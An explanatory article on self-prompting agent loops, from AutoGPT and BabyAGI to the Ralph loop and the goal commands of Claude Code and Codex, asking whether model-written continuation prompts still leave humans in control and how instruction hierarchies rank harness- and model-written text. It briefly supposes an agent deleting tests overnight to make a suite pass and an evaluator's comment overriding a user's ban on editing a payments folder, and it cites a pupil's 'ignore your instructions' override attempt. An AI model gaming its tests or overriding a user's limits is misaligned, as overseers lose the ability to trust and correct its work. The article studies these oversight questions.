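# Self-prompting agent loops and whether a model-written prompt still counts as human control

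## What is a self-prompting agent loop, and why does it raise a question about control?

A self-prompting agent loop is software that keeps an AI model working by giving it its next instruction without a person typing it. The instruction may be a fixed sentence from a template, a repeat of the original request, or text that the model wrote itself. So far, the main users are programmers, who run these loops around coding agents, which are AI models that can use tools to read and change files and run commands. The first well-known loops date from 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built them into their own products, and some of the people who make those products began to talk as if typing instructions to an agent were obsolete.

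Boris Cherny, the creator and head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said at least three times that he no longer prompts Claude himself. The first was in an interview with the podcast Acquired, which Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* dates to 2 June 2026. WorkOS, the company that presented the event, reports in *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026) that he now writes loops that prompt Claude. On 8 June he told a conference in Aspen that "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he...*). The best-known version is from a CNBC interview quoted in The Indian Express: "I don't write the prompt anymore. Claude writes the prompt." Neither that article nor Jacobs's *Meet "loop engineering"*, which carries the same quotation, dates the interview.

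Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, posted a "monthly reminder" on X that developers "shouldn't be prompting coding agents anymore" and should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". Jacobs's article shows the date 11 June beside an embedded post by Steinberger, but Osmani (2026) had already quoted the advice in *Loop Engineering* on 7 June, and The Indian Express also gives 7 June.

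Cherny's versions are slightly different claims. A loop that prompts Claude could be a few lines of code that send the same sentence repeatedly. "Claude writes the prompt" is a stronger claim, because it means the wording comes from a model. He later told CNBC that he now talks to a different Claude, one that is "kind of coordinating" the rest. So he still gives instructions, but to one Claude that then instructs the others.

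Both men work for companies that sell these tools and the computing time that loops use, and neither is a typical user. Cherny said in Aspen that on some days he manages thousands or tens of thousands of agents; Steinberger jokes about having no limit on his usage. There is a little evidence from customers. According to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the finance-software company Ramp, automations now start more agent sessions at Ramp than people do, though this too is a vendor's interview with a satisfied client. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, wrote more cautiously that the old way of working "is kind of over, or at least some think it's going to be".

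### Prompts, steps and turns

The old way follows from how a language model runs. Software first cuts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words). The model uses these to compute a next token, then another, until it produces a marker that ends the reply. It then computes nothing more until a program calls it again.

A model by itself can only produce text. A harness turns it into an agent. The harness is ordinary software that builds the prompt, carries out the actions the model requests, and determines whether to call the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a small example. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed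 format for the harness to run something, in this case the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. A step is one model output together with the tool call it leads to.

The steps continue until the model produces a message with no tool call, which in Bolin's example is a report that it has added the diagram. The harness then ends the turn and returns the cursor to the user's text box. When the user complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed, a second turn begins.

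Even in this exchange, the user's words are a small part of the prompt. Codex puts standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do to which files, and the name of the current folder before them. It also sends the whole conversation so far with every call. When that history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Prompts therefore already contain text that no user typed, and an objection to loops on that ground alone would apply to every coding agent.

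Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn before it hands back to the user, so even an assistant that answers and then waits may already do a good deal without supervision.

### The inner cycle and the outer loop

The word "loop" refers to two kinds of repetition. In the inner cycle, as in Bolin's example, the model acts, observes the result and acts again, all within a turn. The outer loop begins after the model ends that cycle with its closing message, when software, rather than a person, starts another turn.

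*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) draws this distinction from practice. Armin Ronacher works on Pi, a harness on which other people have been building outer loops. In the pattern he sees everywhere, a machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops, and then a harness determines whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness may add a message to the same session, open a fresh session with altered context, or pass the task to another machine. Work on the task can therefore continue past the point at which the model would normally have reported that it was done.

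The summary in OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* fits the same division. An ordinary prompt runs "ask -> work -> result -> wait". A goal, the product's name for a persistent objective, has no waiting step and runs "work -> check -> continue or complete".

A person can come into the process at two points, before a single tool call and after a whole turn, and separate settings govern them. Anthropic explains this in its documentation for Claude Code. Auto mode approves tool calls, so that the user no longer has to confirm them one at a time. The goal command starts new turns. Neither does the other's job, which gives four combinations:

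| Setting in Claude Code | Before a tool call | After a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no goal | The user confirms any call that the settings don't already allow | The user types the next prompt |
| Auto mode, no goal | Auto mode approves the call | The user types the next prompt |
| Manual mode with a goal | The user confirms any call that the settings don't already allow | A second model checks the goal; if it is unmet, a new turn starts |
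| Auto mode with a goal | Auto mode approves the call | A second model checks the goal; if it is unmet, a new turn starts |

Someone who sets a goal in manual mode may still have to answer many permission requests, and the run stops at each one until they do. Only the combination in the last row lets a run continue overnight without anyone present, and Anthropic recommends it for unattended work.

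Some loops begin a run without a person. Software Mansion sorts loops into four types by what starts the next turn and what stops it. Two of the types start on a schedule or on an event such as a failed test. Steinberger has Codex run every five minutes to maintain his code repositories and assign work. In a morning routine that Osmani describes, an automation reads the previous day's test failures, the open issues and the recent changes, and records what it finds. For each finding worth pursuing, one agent drafts a fix and another reviews it. The loop then submits the change, updates the ticket and puts whatever it can't handle in an inbox for Osmani. He designed the routine once and points out that he prompted none of those steps.

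Cherny said in Aspen that Claude searches GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and X for ideas about what to build next, and that he often wakes to find it has already acted on several of them. This loop supplies the task as well as the next instruction. A harness that repeats one person's request until the tests pass is also called a loop, but there the person sets the task.

### From AutoGPT to the goal command

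The technique predates the publicity of June 2026. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs that let a language model work through tasks it generates, appeared in spring 2023. In 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published the Ralph loop, which runs a coding agent repeatedly on one prompt. Ronacher links to it to show that the outer loop isn't new, and says he and others have been running versions of it since the early days of Claude Code.

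Goal commands appeared in spring 2026. Codex has had one since version 0.128.0, and Inventive HQ dates the first Claude Code release with the command to 11 May. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has a command with the same name. In the company's example, it starts with a budget of 20 turns.

These commands mostly changed who can run a loop. Osmani recalls that a year earlier, a developer who wanted one wrote many shell scripts and maintained them indefinitely. Now a user types `/goal` and a sentence. The work doesn't have to be code, either. Jacobs quotes Claire Vo, who hosts a podcast on working with AI, telling users of Anthropic's Cowork that anyone with a scheduled task there has already written a loop.

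### What goes when the wait goes

After a chat assistant answers, it waits for a person to type the next instruction. That person can first read the answer, then redirect the work or close the window. A self-prompting loop continues without this wait, which raises the question of whether a person still controls the work.

The loss of control is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI advises users to set a goal when they would otherwise type messages like "Keep going" and "Run the benchmark again" after every turn. If a person contributes nothing else, a template can send those messages just as well. But the person who typed "Keep going" usually had the result on the screen and could have typed something else. The message carried almost no information, so any control came from reading the result first. A user who typed it without reading had already given up that control, even without a loop.

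Users can still intervene while a loop runs. A Claude Code user can clear a goal while it runs, and Codex holds back its next automatic turn whenever a message from the user is in the queue. But a loop continues by default unless the person intervenes, even while they are asleep, whereas a chat assistant stops until the person does something.

A run that began with one human prompt raises two questions about control. The first is whether that prompt still governs what the agent does at the fortieth turn, when its latest instruction may be another model's comment on the thirty-ninth. The second is whether anyone looks at the steps in between. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. An agent told to make a test suite pass might pursue that aim all night while nobody notices which tests it deleted to get there. Conversely, a developer who watches every command may see a run drift from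 its objective and be in a good position to stop it.

People who build and use loops disagree about how much of a role the person still has. OpenAI calls a goal a "user-controlled completion contract", in which the user sets the outcome, constraints and limits in advance and the agent works within them. Software Mansion likewise says that people who no longer write the prompts are still responsible, since they choose what is safe to automate, define the check and review the changes. On this view, people now exercise control by designing the loop instead of writing each instruction.

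Ronacher isn't persuaded, at least for code he means to keep. When a model reports that it is done, he reviews the work, which he has usually steered along the way. In an outer loop, another machine judges that report, and he writes that he is "not sure what my role even is". He also objects to the quality of the code. He finds that models tend to respond to each local failure by adding another local defence, and that a loop accumulates these until the program looks sturdier but is harder to understand. This is one experienced programmer's judgement, and he offers no measurements. He grants that loops already do very well at translating code between languages, performance experiments and security scanning. Most of that work either transforms existing code or produces results that nobody has to maintain.

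Osmani likes the technique more than Ronacher does but has much the same worry. He writes that a loop that runs unattended also makes its mistakes unattended. In a revised version of the essay for the publisher O'Reilly, he adds that his own product would get worse if he stopped reviewing the code or left all repairs to automated loops. He also thinks two people can build the same loop and get opposite results, because one uses it to speed up work they understand and the other uses it to avoid understanding the work. If he is right, to tell whether a person is in control of a run, one would have to know what that person read and when, as well as how the software works.

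## Where does the next instruction in a loop come from?

Each new step or turn in a loop starts with text sent to the model, and that text often has more than one author. A programmer may have written the template months earlier, the user's request may be inserted into it, and a model may have added the part about the current work. It helps to ask both who wrote the message that restarts the model and how the model learns what to do next, because in most loops the answers differ.

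### Two loops from 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* LangChain, an open-source toolkit for linking model calls, soon had its own version, with code short enough to follow line by line.

In Auto-GPT, the user supplies a list of goals. On each pass, the program builds a prompt from those goals, notes from a memory store, the message history and the closing sentence "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above". The format appears in a logged prompt on the machine-learning site Weights & Biases, under the title *auto gpt*. The model must return its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan in short bullets, self-criticism, a summary for the user and a single command. The program runs the command and adds the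 closing sentence, the reply and the result to the history. It then calls the model again, repeating the process until the model returns the command for finishing.

The closing sentence, or trigger, never changes. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces part of a run in which a command has just returned the meanings of different roses. The trigger that follows doesn't mention roses, so the model has to work out its next command from the user's goals, the result and the plan it wrote on the previous pass. A programmer wrote the trigger, but it doesn't specify the task. The post's author also thought the program put each reply into the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the history, but wasn't sure of having read the code correctly.

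Both the log and LangChain's code label the trigger as a user message, so after fifty passes the history holds fifty "user" messages that nobody typed.

LangChain's version can also ask a person for feedback after each command. Whatever the person types goes into the memory store instead of the message history, so it reaches the model only if a later memory search retrieves it, whereas the fixed sentence reaches the model every time. The code also adds a line break before the typed text before comparing it with "q" and "stop", so neither word can end the run.

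BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle. Kahn reports that he had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether he could automate the whole company. In the README of *babyagi* (Nakajima, 2023), he describes a pared-down script of 105 lines. It makes three separate calls to a model: one carries out a task, one writes new tasks based on the result, and one puts the task list in order. His original only produced text, but other developers later connected it to tools that could act on the internet.

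LangChain's version of the loop comes down to this:

```
objective = text from the user
tasks     = ["Make a todo list"]       # default first task

repeat:
    task   = take the first item off tasks
    names  = up to 5 earlier tasks, those most similar to the objective
    result = MODEL(objective, names, task)          # do the task
    save task and result
    new    = MODEL(objective, task, result, tasks)  # write new tasks
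    tasks  = tasks + new
    tasks  = MODEL(objective, tasks)                # reorder the list
```

The user's objective goes into all three calls. Programmers wrote the fixed text around it. For example, the task-writing prompt in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* opens by addressing the model as a "task creation AI". But a model writes the task from the second pass onwards, and even the first task is a programmer's default unless the user replaces it.

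The code gives the model a good deal of power over the task list. Every non-blank line that the task-writing call produces becomes a task. The program then replaces the old list with whatever the ordering call returns, so if the model omits or rewords a task at that step, the change stays.

The call that carries out a task doesn't include earlier results either. The program saves them, but it retrieves only the names of earlier tasks. A result can therefore affect later work only through the new tasks the model writes, so if the model overlooks its importance at that point, later calls won't take it into account. In AutoGPT, the results stay in the history, where the model can read them again.

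### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley's Ralph loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, does away with almost all of this machinery. Its simplest form is one line for the Bash command shell:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends the contents of a file called PROMPT.md to Claude Code, waits for the session to end, and repeats this indefinitely. Each session starts with no memory of the one before. Huntley does this because he finds that results get worse as a session's usable space fills up, which he puts at about 170,000 tokens.

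*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* includes the prompt Huntley used to build a programming language called CURSED. A person wrote the whole prompt. It directs the agent to study the specifications, read a file called fix_plan.md, choose the most important items, implement them, run the tests, commit the changes and update the plan. Huntley insists on one item per pass but says the limit can loosen as a project progresses, and the printed prompt has the agent choose ten.

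The prompt is identical on every pass, but the files change, so the agent doesn't keep repeating the same work. The agent updates fix_plan.md by adding the bugs it finds and removing the items it completes. It also maintains AGENT.md, which explains how to build and run the project. When it writes a test, the prompt has it record why the test matters, because later sessions won't have the reasoning behind it. A model wrote the specifications after a long conversation with Huntley, and the prompt allows the agent to change them if it finds inconsistencies. So the human prompt mostly refers the agent to documents that a model wrote and can rewrite.

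The model also chooses the task. Huntley writes that users have to trust it to decide what is most important. AI Hero's *tips for ai coding with ralph wiggum* includes a script that prompts the model to choose "the one YOU decide has the highest priority" as its next task. The page presents this as the attraction of the method, because otherwise a person has to write a prompt for each phase of a project.

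Huntley himself keeps revising the "same prompt" that a Ralph loop runs. He watches the output for bad habits and adds a sentence to the prompt to correct each one. The agent would sometimes search the code, miss a function that already existed and write it again, so he added an instruction not to assume that anything was missing. In another addition, written in capitals, he forbids placeholder code and threatens to yell at the agent. He watches the plan in fix_plan.md "like a hawk", often throws it out, and then runs a different prompt to have the agent write a new one. Once, when there were too many compiler errors to fit in Claude's context, he gave them to Google's Gemini, which wrote the plan for the next passes.

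He took a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing uses. Sessions read the faulty text in the meantime, which he says wasted a lot of time. When a loop repeats a prompt, it also repeats any errors in the prompt and in the files it points to.

In other versions, ordinary software chooses the task. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a setup, taken from the developer Ryan Carson, in which a script reads a list of small tasks, finds the next unfinished one and builds a prompt around it. Someone writes the list in advance, possibly with a model's help. Between sessions, the loop relies on four records: the history of code changes, a progress log, the task list with its pass or fail marks, and a file of lessons called AGENTS.md.

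That last file soon mixes instructions from people with the agent's own notes. In Osmani's example, a developer sees the agent use an outdated interface, corrects it and tells it to record the correction in AGENTS.md before continuing. The agent records its own discoveries in the same file, so unless someone labels the entry, the agent in a later session can't tell whether a person set the rule or the agent inferred it in an earlier session.

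### Goal commands

The goal commands of 2026 build this kind of loop into the product. In Claude Code, the user types a condition after `/goal`, for example that all the tests in a folder pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, the condition serves as the first instruction, so work begins at once without a separate prompt, and a second model, the evaluator, judges each turn against it.

When a turn ends, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator, by default a small, fast model. The evaluator returns one of three verdicts (met, not yet met, or impossible) and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. The user's sentence starts the first turn, but a model-written reason guides the second and usually the turns after that.

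The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it bases its reason on what the agent has already brought into the conversation. The guidance for turn 5 may therefore be one model's comment on another model's account of turn 4. The two models can also keep replying to each other without making progress, and the harness ends the loop if Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool.

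Some turns in a goal run start in other ways. If the agent has left a long test running in the background, the harness skips the evaluation, then delivers the result as a new turn when the test finishes. If background work delays the goal for half an hour, the harness sends Claude a check-in with a list of the running tasks and a request to read their output, wait if they are making progress, and fix or stop any that are stuck. Programmers wrote that request, and the harness fills in the list.

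The command uses a stop hook, a more general Claude Code feature that runs when the agent is about to finish. A developer can write a stop hook that runs a script instead of a model, so that no second model helps decide whether the agent continues. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin with nearly 200,000 installs, uses a stop hook to resend the user's original prompt whenever the session tries to exit. Huntley writes that the plugin "isn't it". A stop hook can therefore restart the agent with a person's words or a model's, depending on what the developer attaches to it.

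In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) called the /goal command OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop and said it appeared to work mainly through two text files, one for continuing and one for when the budget runs out. Unlike Ralph, the command stays in the same thread, which is one continuing conversation and its record of files, commands and results. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex stores the objective as part of the thread's state.

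After each turn, Codex checks whether it may start another. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, by Shi, reconstructs these checks from the source code. The thread must be idle, with no user message waiting. The goal must be active and within its limits, and Codex can't be in Plan mode, where it proposes work without carrying it out. The previous automatic turn must also have done something, so that Codex doesn't keep starting turns in which the model only says it will continue. If all these conditions hold, Codex inserts a continuation prompt and starts the next turn.

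*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the same code by a developer who writes as 60ke, quotes the prompt. It begins "Continue working toward the active thread goal", repeats the user's objective in full, and then lists how many tokens the agent has used and how many it has left. The rest instructs the model to treat completion as unproven until it has checked the evidence, not to redefine success around an easier task, and to report that it is blocked only after the same obstacle has persisted for three goal turns in a row.

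OpenAI supplied all of that text apart from the objective, and the harness filled in the numbers. None of it concerns the particular state of the work. Neither account of the code includes a second model that comments on each turn, and the working model marks the goal complete. The instruction about what to try next therefore comes from the thread, mainly from the agent's own latest results and remarks. OpenAI encourages this in its fuller sample goal, which has Codex record, between iterations, "what changed, what the benchmark showed, and the next best experiment to try". A user who includes that clause is asking the agent to write its own next instruction, which the template then tells it to carry out.

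Even the objective may not be in the user's own words. For people who know the task but not the goal, OpenAI suggests describing the work in plain language, letting Codex draft the goal, and then reviewing and tightening the draft before activating it. After every turn, Codex would then repeat text that a model had written and a person had approved.

With the details removed, both products run the same loop:

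```
goal    = text from the user
message = goal

repeat:
    run a full turn of the agent on message    # often many tool calls
    if the loop has reached a stopping point: stop
    message = NEXT(goal, conversation)

# Claude Code: NEXT returns the evaluator's reason
# Codex:       NEXT returns a template with the goal pasted in
```

With Hermes Agent's goal command, a judge model checks the agent's last response after every turn, and the harness sends a continuation prompt if the goal isn't yet satisfied. The command takes its core idea from Codex, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, but the implementation is independent.

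### Templates, repeated prompts and model-written text

The next instruction in these loops comes from a fixed template, a human prompt that the software repeats, or a model. Several loops combine these sources.

| Loop | Text that restarts the model | Who wrote it | Where the next piece of work comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | A fixed trigger | A programmer | The model's plan and results in the history |
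| BabyAGI | A task inside a template | A model, within a programmer's frame | The list that the model writes and reorders |
| Ralph loop | The original prompt | The user | Plan files that the model maintains |
| Claude Code goal | The evaluator's reason | A second model | The reason, and the conversation so far |
| Codex goal | A template containing the objective | OpenAI and the user | The conversation so far |

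A fixed template can make a model continue and influence how it works, as OpenAI's demand for an audit does, but its author knew nothing about this user's project. A repeated human prompt shows the model the user's exact words, including any constraints, on every pass. Because the user wrote it before the run began, it can't account for something that happened at turn 12 unless the user edits it, as Huntley does.

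The model therefore has to make the adjustments through the text it writes. Tool results also change from one step to the next, and a failed test can narrow the options considerably, but it only shows that there is a fault. The model has to decide whether to repair the code, change the test or work on something else, and then record that decision where it will be available in the next step. BabyAGI puts it in the next prompt, a Ralph loop puts it in a file, and AutoGPT and Codex keep it in the history.

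Boris Cherny says both that he writes loops that prompt Claude and that Claude writes the prompt. These claims are closer than they first appear, because even if a loop only resends one human sentence, a model provides the detailed direction for the next pass.

Where the model leaves its directions affects how easily a person can change them. Huntley can open fix_plan.md, delete it and tell the model to write a new one. In Claude Code, the user can press a key to read the reason for each verdict, and the status view shows the latest reason. Codex's continuation prompt is what 60ke calls a hidden user message, although the user can see the agent's report from the previous turn. To change the course of a Codex goal, the user can type a message or edit the objective. If the user edits the objective, the harness inserts another template containing the new objective and an instruction to drop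 work that served only the old one.

Compaction produces model-written direction too, and users may not think of it as an instruction at all. Codex discards less relevant details when it shortens the history, and it can do so repeatedly over a long task, according to OpenAI's documentation. From then on, the agent works partly from a model's account of what it has done and what remains. A goal gives some protection here, because Codex stores the objective separately and puts the original wording back with each continuation prompt. A constraint that the user mentioned only in conversation depends on the summary. (How much goes missing is a matter for the experiments on long runs.)

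When a coordinating agent writes the prompts, they may contain none of the human's words. Osmani describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, in which planner agents read the whole codebase and created tasks for worker agents, which carried them out without considering the project as a whole. A judge agent then assessed whether the project had met its goal. Hundreds of agents working this way produced over a million lines of code for a web browser in a week.

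The Ralph loop contains a smaller version of the same arrangement. Huntley wants the main agent to act mainly as a scheduler that hands searching, summarising and file-writing to subagents, which are separate agents with their own contexts. His prompt permits up to 500 subagents at once, but the main agent writes each one's instructions.

Osmani also describes a system called Compound Product, which extends the automation to the choice of project. One loop reads daily reports and identifies what to build, another turns that into a plan with tasks, and a third writes the code. A person set up the system, but a model wrote the coding agent's objective, so the agent has no human request for that feature to refer back to.

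### One goal, forty messages

OpenAI's guide includes a sample goal that is useful for counting how many instructions a person and the model each write. An online shop wants to reduce its checkout's p95 latency, the time within which 95 per cent of requests finish, to below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while its correctness tests all pass. The guide specifies that neither an improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds nor a time below 120 with failing tests would complete the goal. The run below follows those rules, but its other figures and all the engineering decisions are invented for illustration.

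In turn 1, the user writes the goal. The agent runs the benchmark, which takes 180 milliseconds, and reads the checkout code. In its closing message, the agent reports that the program queries the database separately for every item in the basket, and it proposes combining the queries.

**Turn 2.** Codex inserts the continuation prompt, which is OpenAI's template with the user's goal inside. The agent combines the queries, then runs the benchmark and the tests. The tests pass, but the benchmark time is 135 milliseconds. The agent proposes keeping prices in a cache, a temporary store that is quicker to read than the database.

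In **turn 3**, the same template arrives with new token counts. The agent adds the cache, and the benchmark falls to 112 milliseconds. Two tests fail because customers who enter a discount code still see the old price. The agent proposes refreshing the cache whenever a discount applies.

In turn 4, the agent receives another continuation prompt, makes the repair, and runs both checks. The tests pass again, but the refresh adds time, which brings the benchmark back up to 124. The agent notices that the checkout waits for the receipt email to go out before responding to the customer, and proposes sending the email after the response.

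In turn 5, the agent receives a fourth continuation prompt. It moves the email, records a time of 116 milliseconds with every test passing, marks the goal complete and writes its final report.

The five turns contain 40 messages if each tool call, tool result, closing message and turn-starting message counts as one. The agent made two tool calls in the first turn, three in each of the next three and four in the last, including the call that marked the goal complete. That makes 15 calls and 15 results. The other ten messages are the five closing messages, the user's goal and four continuation prompts. The count excludes the standing instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call to the model.

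The table compares this with two other ways of doing the same work. In Claude Code, an evaluator would judge all five turns, and the agent wouldn't need to call a tool to mark the goal complete. Without a loop, a user might type "Keep going" after each of the first four turns.

| Author | Codex goal | Claude Code goal | User types "Keep going" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Template, with the user's goal inside | 4 | 0 | 0 |
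| Evaluator | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Tools | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 38 |

The user writes very little in any column. In each, the agent proposes the same four changes: combining the queries, adding a cache, refreshing it for discounts and delaying the email. The original goal sets the target, the benchmark and the requirement that tests pass, but mentions none of these changes. A user who reads the report after turn 4, instead of just typing "Keep going", might reply that the receipt has to go out first, perhaps for a reason no test covers. In the Codex run, the agent receives a template prompt to continue after proposing this last change, so it delays the email.

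Claude Code's evaluator would be in the same position. After turn 4, its reason might be that 124 is above 120, which restates the user's condition and leaves the remedy to the agent. If the reason also included that the receipt email looks like the remaining delay, a second model would have contributed to the decision. Anthropic's description specifies only a short reason, so either version would fit.

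A Ralph loop would also complicate the count. If each of the five turns were a fresh session, the user's prompt would appear five times, all as human writing. By authorship, the run would look just as human as the one in which somebody typed after every turn, even though the user wrote the prompt once and could have been away for the rest of the run.

The role labels in the log also don't reliably show who wrote a prompt. 60ke found in the code that Codex delivers its continuation prompts in the user's role, much as AutoGPT's trigger went into the history as a user message three years earlier. Shi is right that the harness generates Codex's continuation prompts and that they aren't new prompts from the user. But counting messages by role gives five from the user in the Codex run, the same number as in the run where a person typed four of them by hand.

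## What authority does an instruction written by the model carry?

A role label affects what the model does as well as how people read the log. AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source, so that a shop's chatbot follows the shop's rules even if a customer tells it to ignore them. When a harness labels its own text as a user message, the model may give that text the same weight as something the user typed.

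### How a model ranks its instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every message one of five roles. Each role has a default level of authority:

| Role | Where the text comes from | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Highest of the five |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Below system |
| User | End users, or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model" | Below developer |
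| Assistant | The model | None |
| Tool | A program, such as a web browser or a test run | None |

Fixed rules in the Spec, which OpenAI calls root rules, rank above all of these, and no message can override them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but no full solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer's message outranks the pupil's. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

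These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the ranking, although both revisions include small edits that OpenAI doesn't describe.

The model can't raise the rank of its own output, because it generates a message's content while the application sets the role. But the application can send model-written text as a user message, and developers can send assistant messages that the model never produced. The role therefore shows how the application labeled the text, and the model has to trust that label. The model also learns the ranking of roles through training, so it can get the ranking wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

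### When the harness writes as the user

60ke found that Codex sends its continuation prompt in the user role rather than the developer role, even though the person who writes a harness is usually a developer in OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's definition allows this because the user role is also the catch-all.

Giving the continuation prompt the same rank as a user message lets the user revise the goal later. Suppose the goal is to reduce checkout latency below 120 milliseconds, and the user then types that 135 is good enough. At equal rank, the newer message replaces the older prompt. If the prompt ranked higher, its instruction to keep working would override the user's message.

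However, the same rule can then work against the user, because unless they also edit the goal, the next continuation prompt repeats the 120-millisecond target, making it the latest instruction. OpenAI also wants the model to consider the intent behind its instructions, so a sensible model would probably accept 135. But it would have to infer that from the conversation, since role and order alone would wrongly favor 120.

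An evaluator's reason is a harder case because a model writes it during the run. Tencent's *Keep CodeBuddy Working Until a Goal Is Met* documents a goal command much like Claude Code's. When the evaluator finds the goal unmet, the harness adds the reason to the history as a user message, flagged `isMeta=true` to mark it as internal. The message begins with "Stop hook feedback", followed by the condition and the reason. If the evaluator gives no reason, the harness uses fallback feedback written by a programmer.

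Suppose the user said at the start not to touch the payments folder, and the evaluator later writes that the remaining failures are in that folder and need fixing. If the model goes by message role and order, the evaluator's comment replaces the user's restriction. The comment's opening words give the model a clue that it didn't come from the user, but Tencent's documentation contains no rule for this conflict. According to the documentation, permission checks and user pauses stay in force throughout the loop, and the model may ask the user for authorisation. A permission check could therefore stop the edit even if the model took the comment as an order.

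Some harnesses also label the human part of the prompt. One published TypeScript implementation of a goal command uses a continuation prompt that opens with the same sentence as Codex's. The implementation labels the stored objective "user-provided data" and instructs the model to treat it as the task to pursue, but not as higher-priority instructions.

The objective is the part of the prompt that a person is most likely to have written, but it may also contain a pasted error report or a paragraph from a website, and OpenAI advises developers to mark off text they don't trust. Under the Spec, quoted or marked-off text has no authority of its own, though the ordinary text around it can give it some. The template does this by making the objective the task, so the user's words direct the work because a programmer has told the model to follow them. The model should give no extra weight to a line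 inside the objective that is presented as coming from the developer.

### Who can start and stop a Codex goal

According to OpenAI, the model in Codex can start a goal as well as pursue one, and it can mark an existing goal complete if the evidence supports that. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or change its status when the budget runs out. So the model can commit a thread to a new objective, but it can't clear one it started by mistake.

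The power to start a goal matters because the harness then repeats the objective in every continuation prompt, whether a person or the model wrote it. OpenAI's guide sets no condition on when the model may start a goal. The Model Spec is stricter and allows the model to pursue only goals that its instructions entail, so any goal the model starts should follow from something it was asked to do.

A later reader might struggle to check who wrote a goal. OpenAI says a goal's stored state includes its objective, lifecycle, budget and progress accounting, but doesn't list its author.

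### Plans, subagents and other models

OpenAI gives the model's own earlier messages no authority and warns against letting them influence how the model interprets higher-ranking principles. For example, an agent that rationalized an exception at turn 12 shouldn't treat that reasoning as a precedent at turn 13.

Agents nevertheless follow their own plans all the time. In its explanation of the Spec, OpenAI expects the model to fill in details autonomously in agentic settings while carefully controlling side effects. Delegation reconciles the two positions. If a user gives Codex a goal that includes recording the next experiment to try, the user has delegated the choice of experiment. The plan's authority comes from the goal, so the plan should lose that authority if it departs from the goal.

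A user who asks for a new feature usually wants the agent to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, even though its contents arrive as a tool result. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that relevant tool outputs can have implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask.

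OpenAI controls subagents more through limits on delegation than through the rank of the instructions they receive. None of its five message roles is for another agent, so a harness has to assign one of them to the main agent's instructions. If it assigns the user's role, the label doesn't show that a model wrote them. Whatever the role, an agent that delegates work must ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they create, stay within the scope the user agreed to and respect any later request to stop. The model also needs explicit authorisation to create subagents.

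OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature in which a developer's setting lets a root agent create a tree of subagents. The subagents share the request's model and available tools. An agent several levels down could receive instructions that other agents have rewritten more than once since a person last contributed.

A rule about scope is useful because it applies no matter who wrote the instruction. If the user ruled out changes to the payments folder, a subagent shouldn't make them, even if another agent asks it to. But unless the harness enforces the limit, the subagent can follow it only if the agent that instructed it passed the limit on. A subagent's report has no authority over the main agent if the harness returns it as a tool result.

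In introducing its constitution for Claude, Anthropic names three principals, or parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. These correspond roughly to OpenAI's system, developer and user levels. Both companies also give a published document the highest authority. Anthropic's more specific guidelines should never conflict with the constitution as a whole, much as OpenAI's system messages can't override the root rules.

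A list of parties alone doesn't settle whose instruction a second model's text is. An evaluator's comment may arrive where an end user's message would, but the evaluator isn't an end user. One could attribute the comment to the company that built the harness or to the user who set the condition. The attribution matters little until the comment conflicts with something the company or the user wanted.

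A model can also help write text that has a great deal of authority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and it lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Whatever those models contributed has authority because Anthropic adopted it and uses the document in training.

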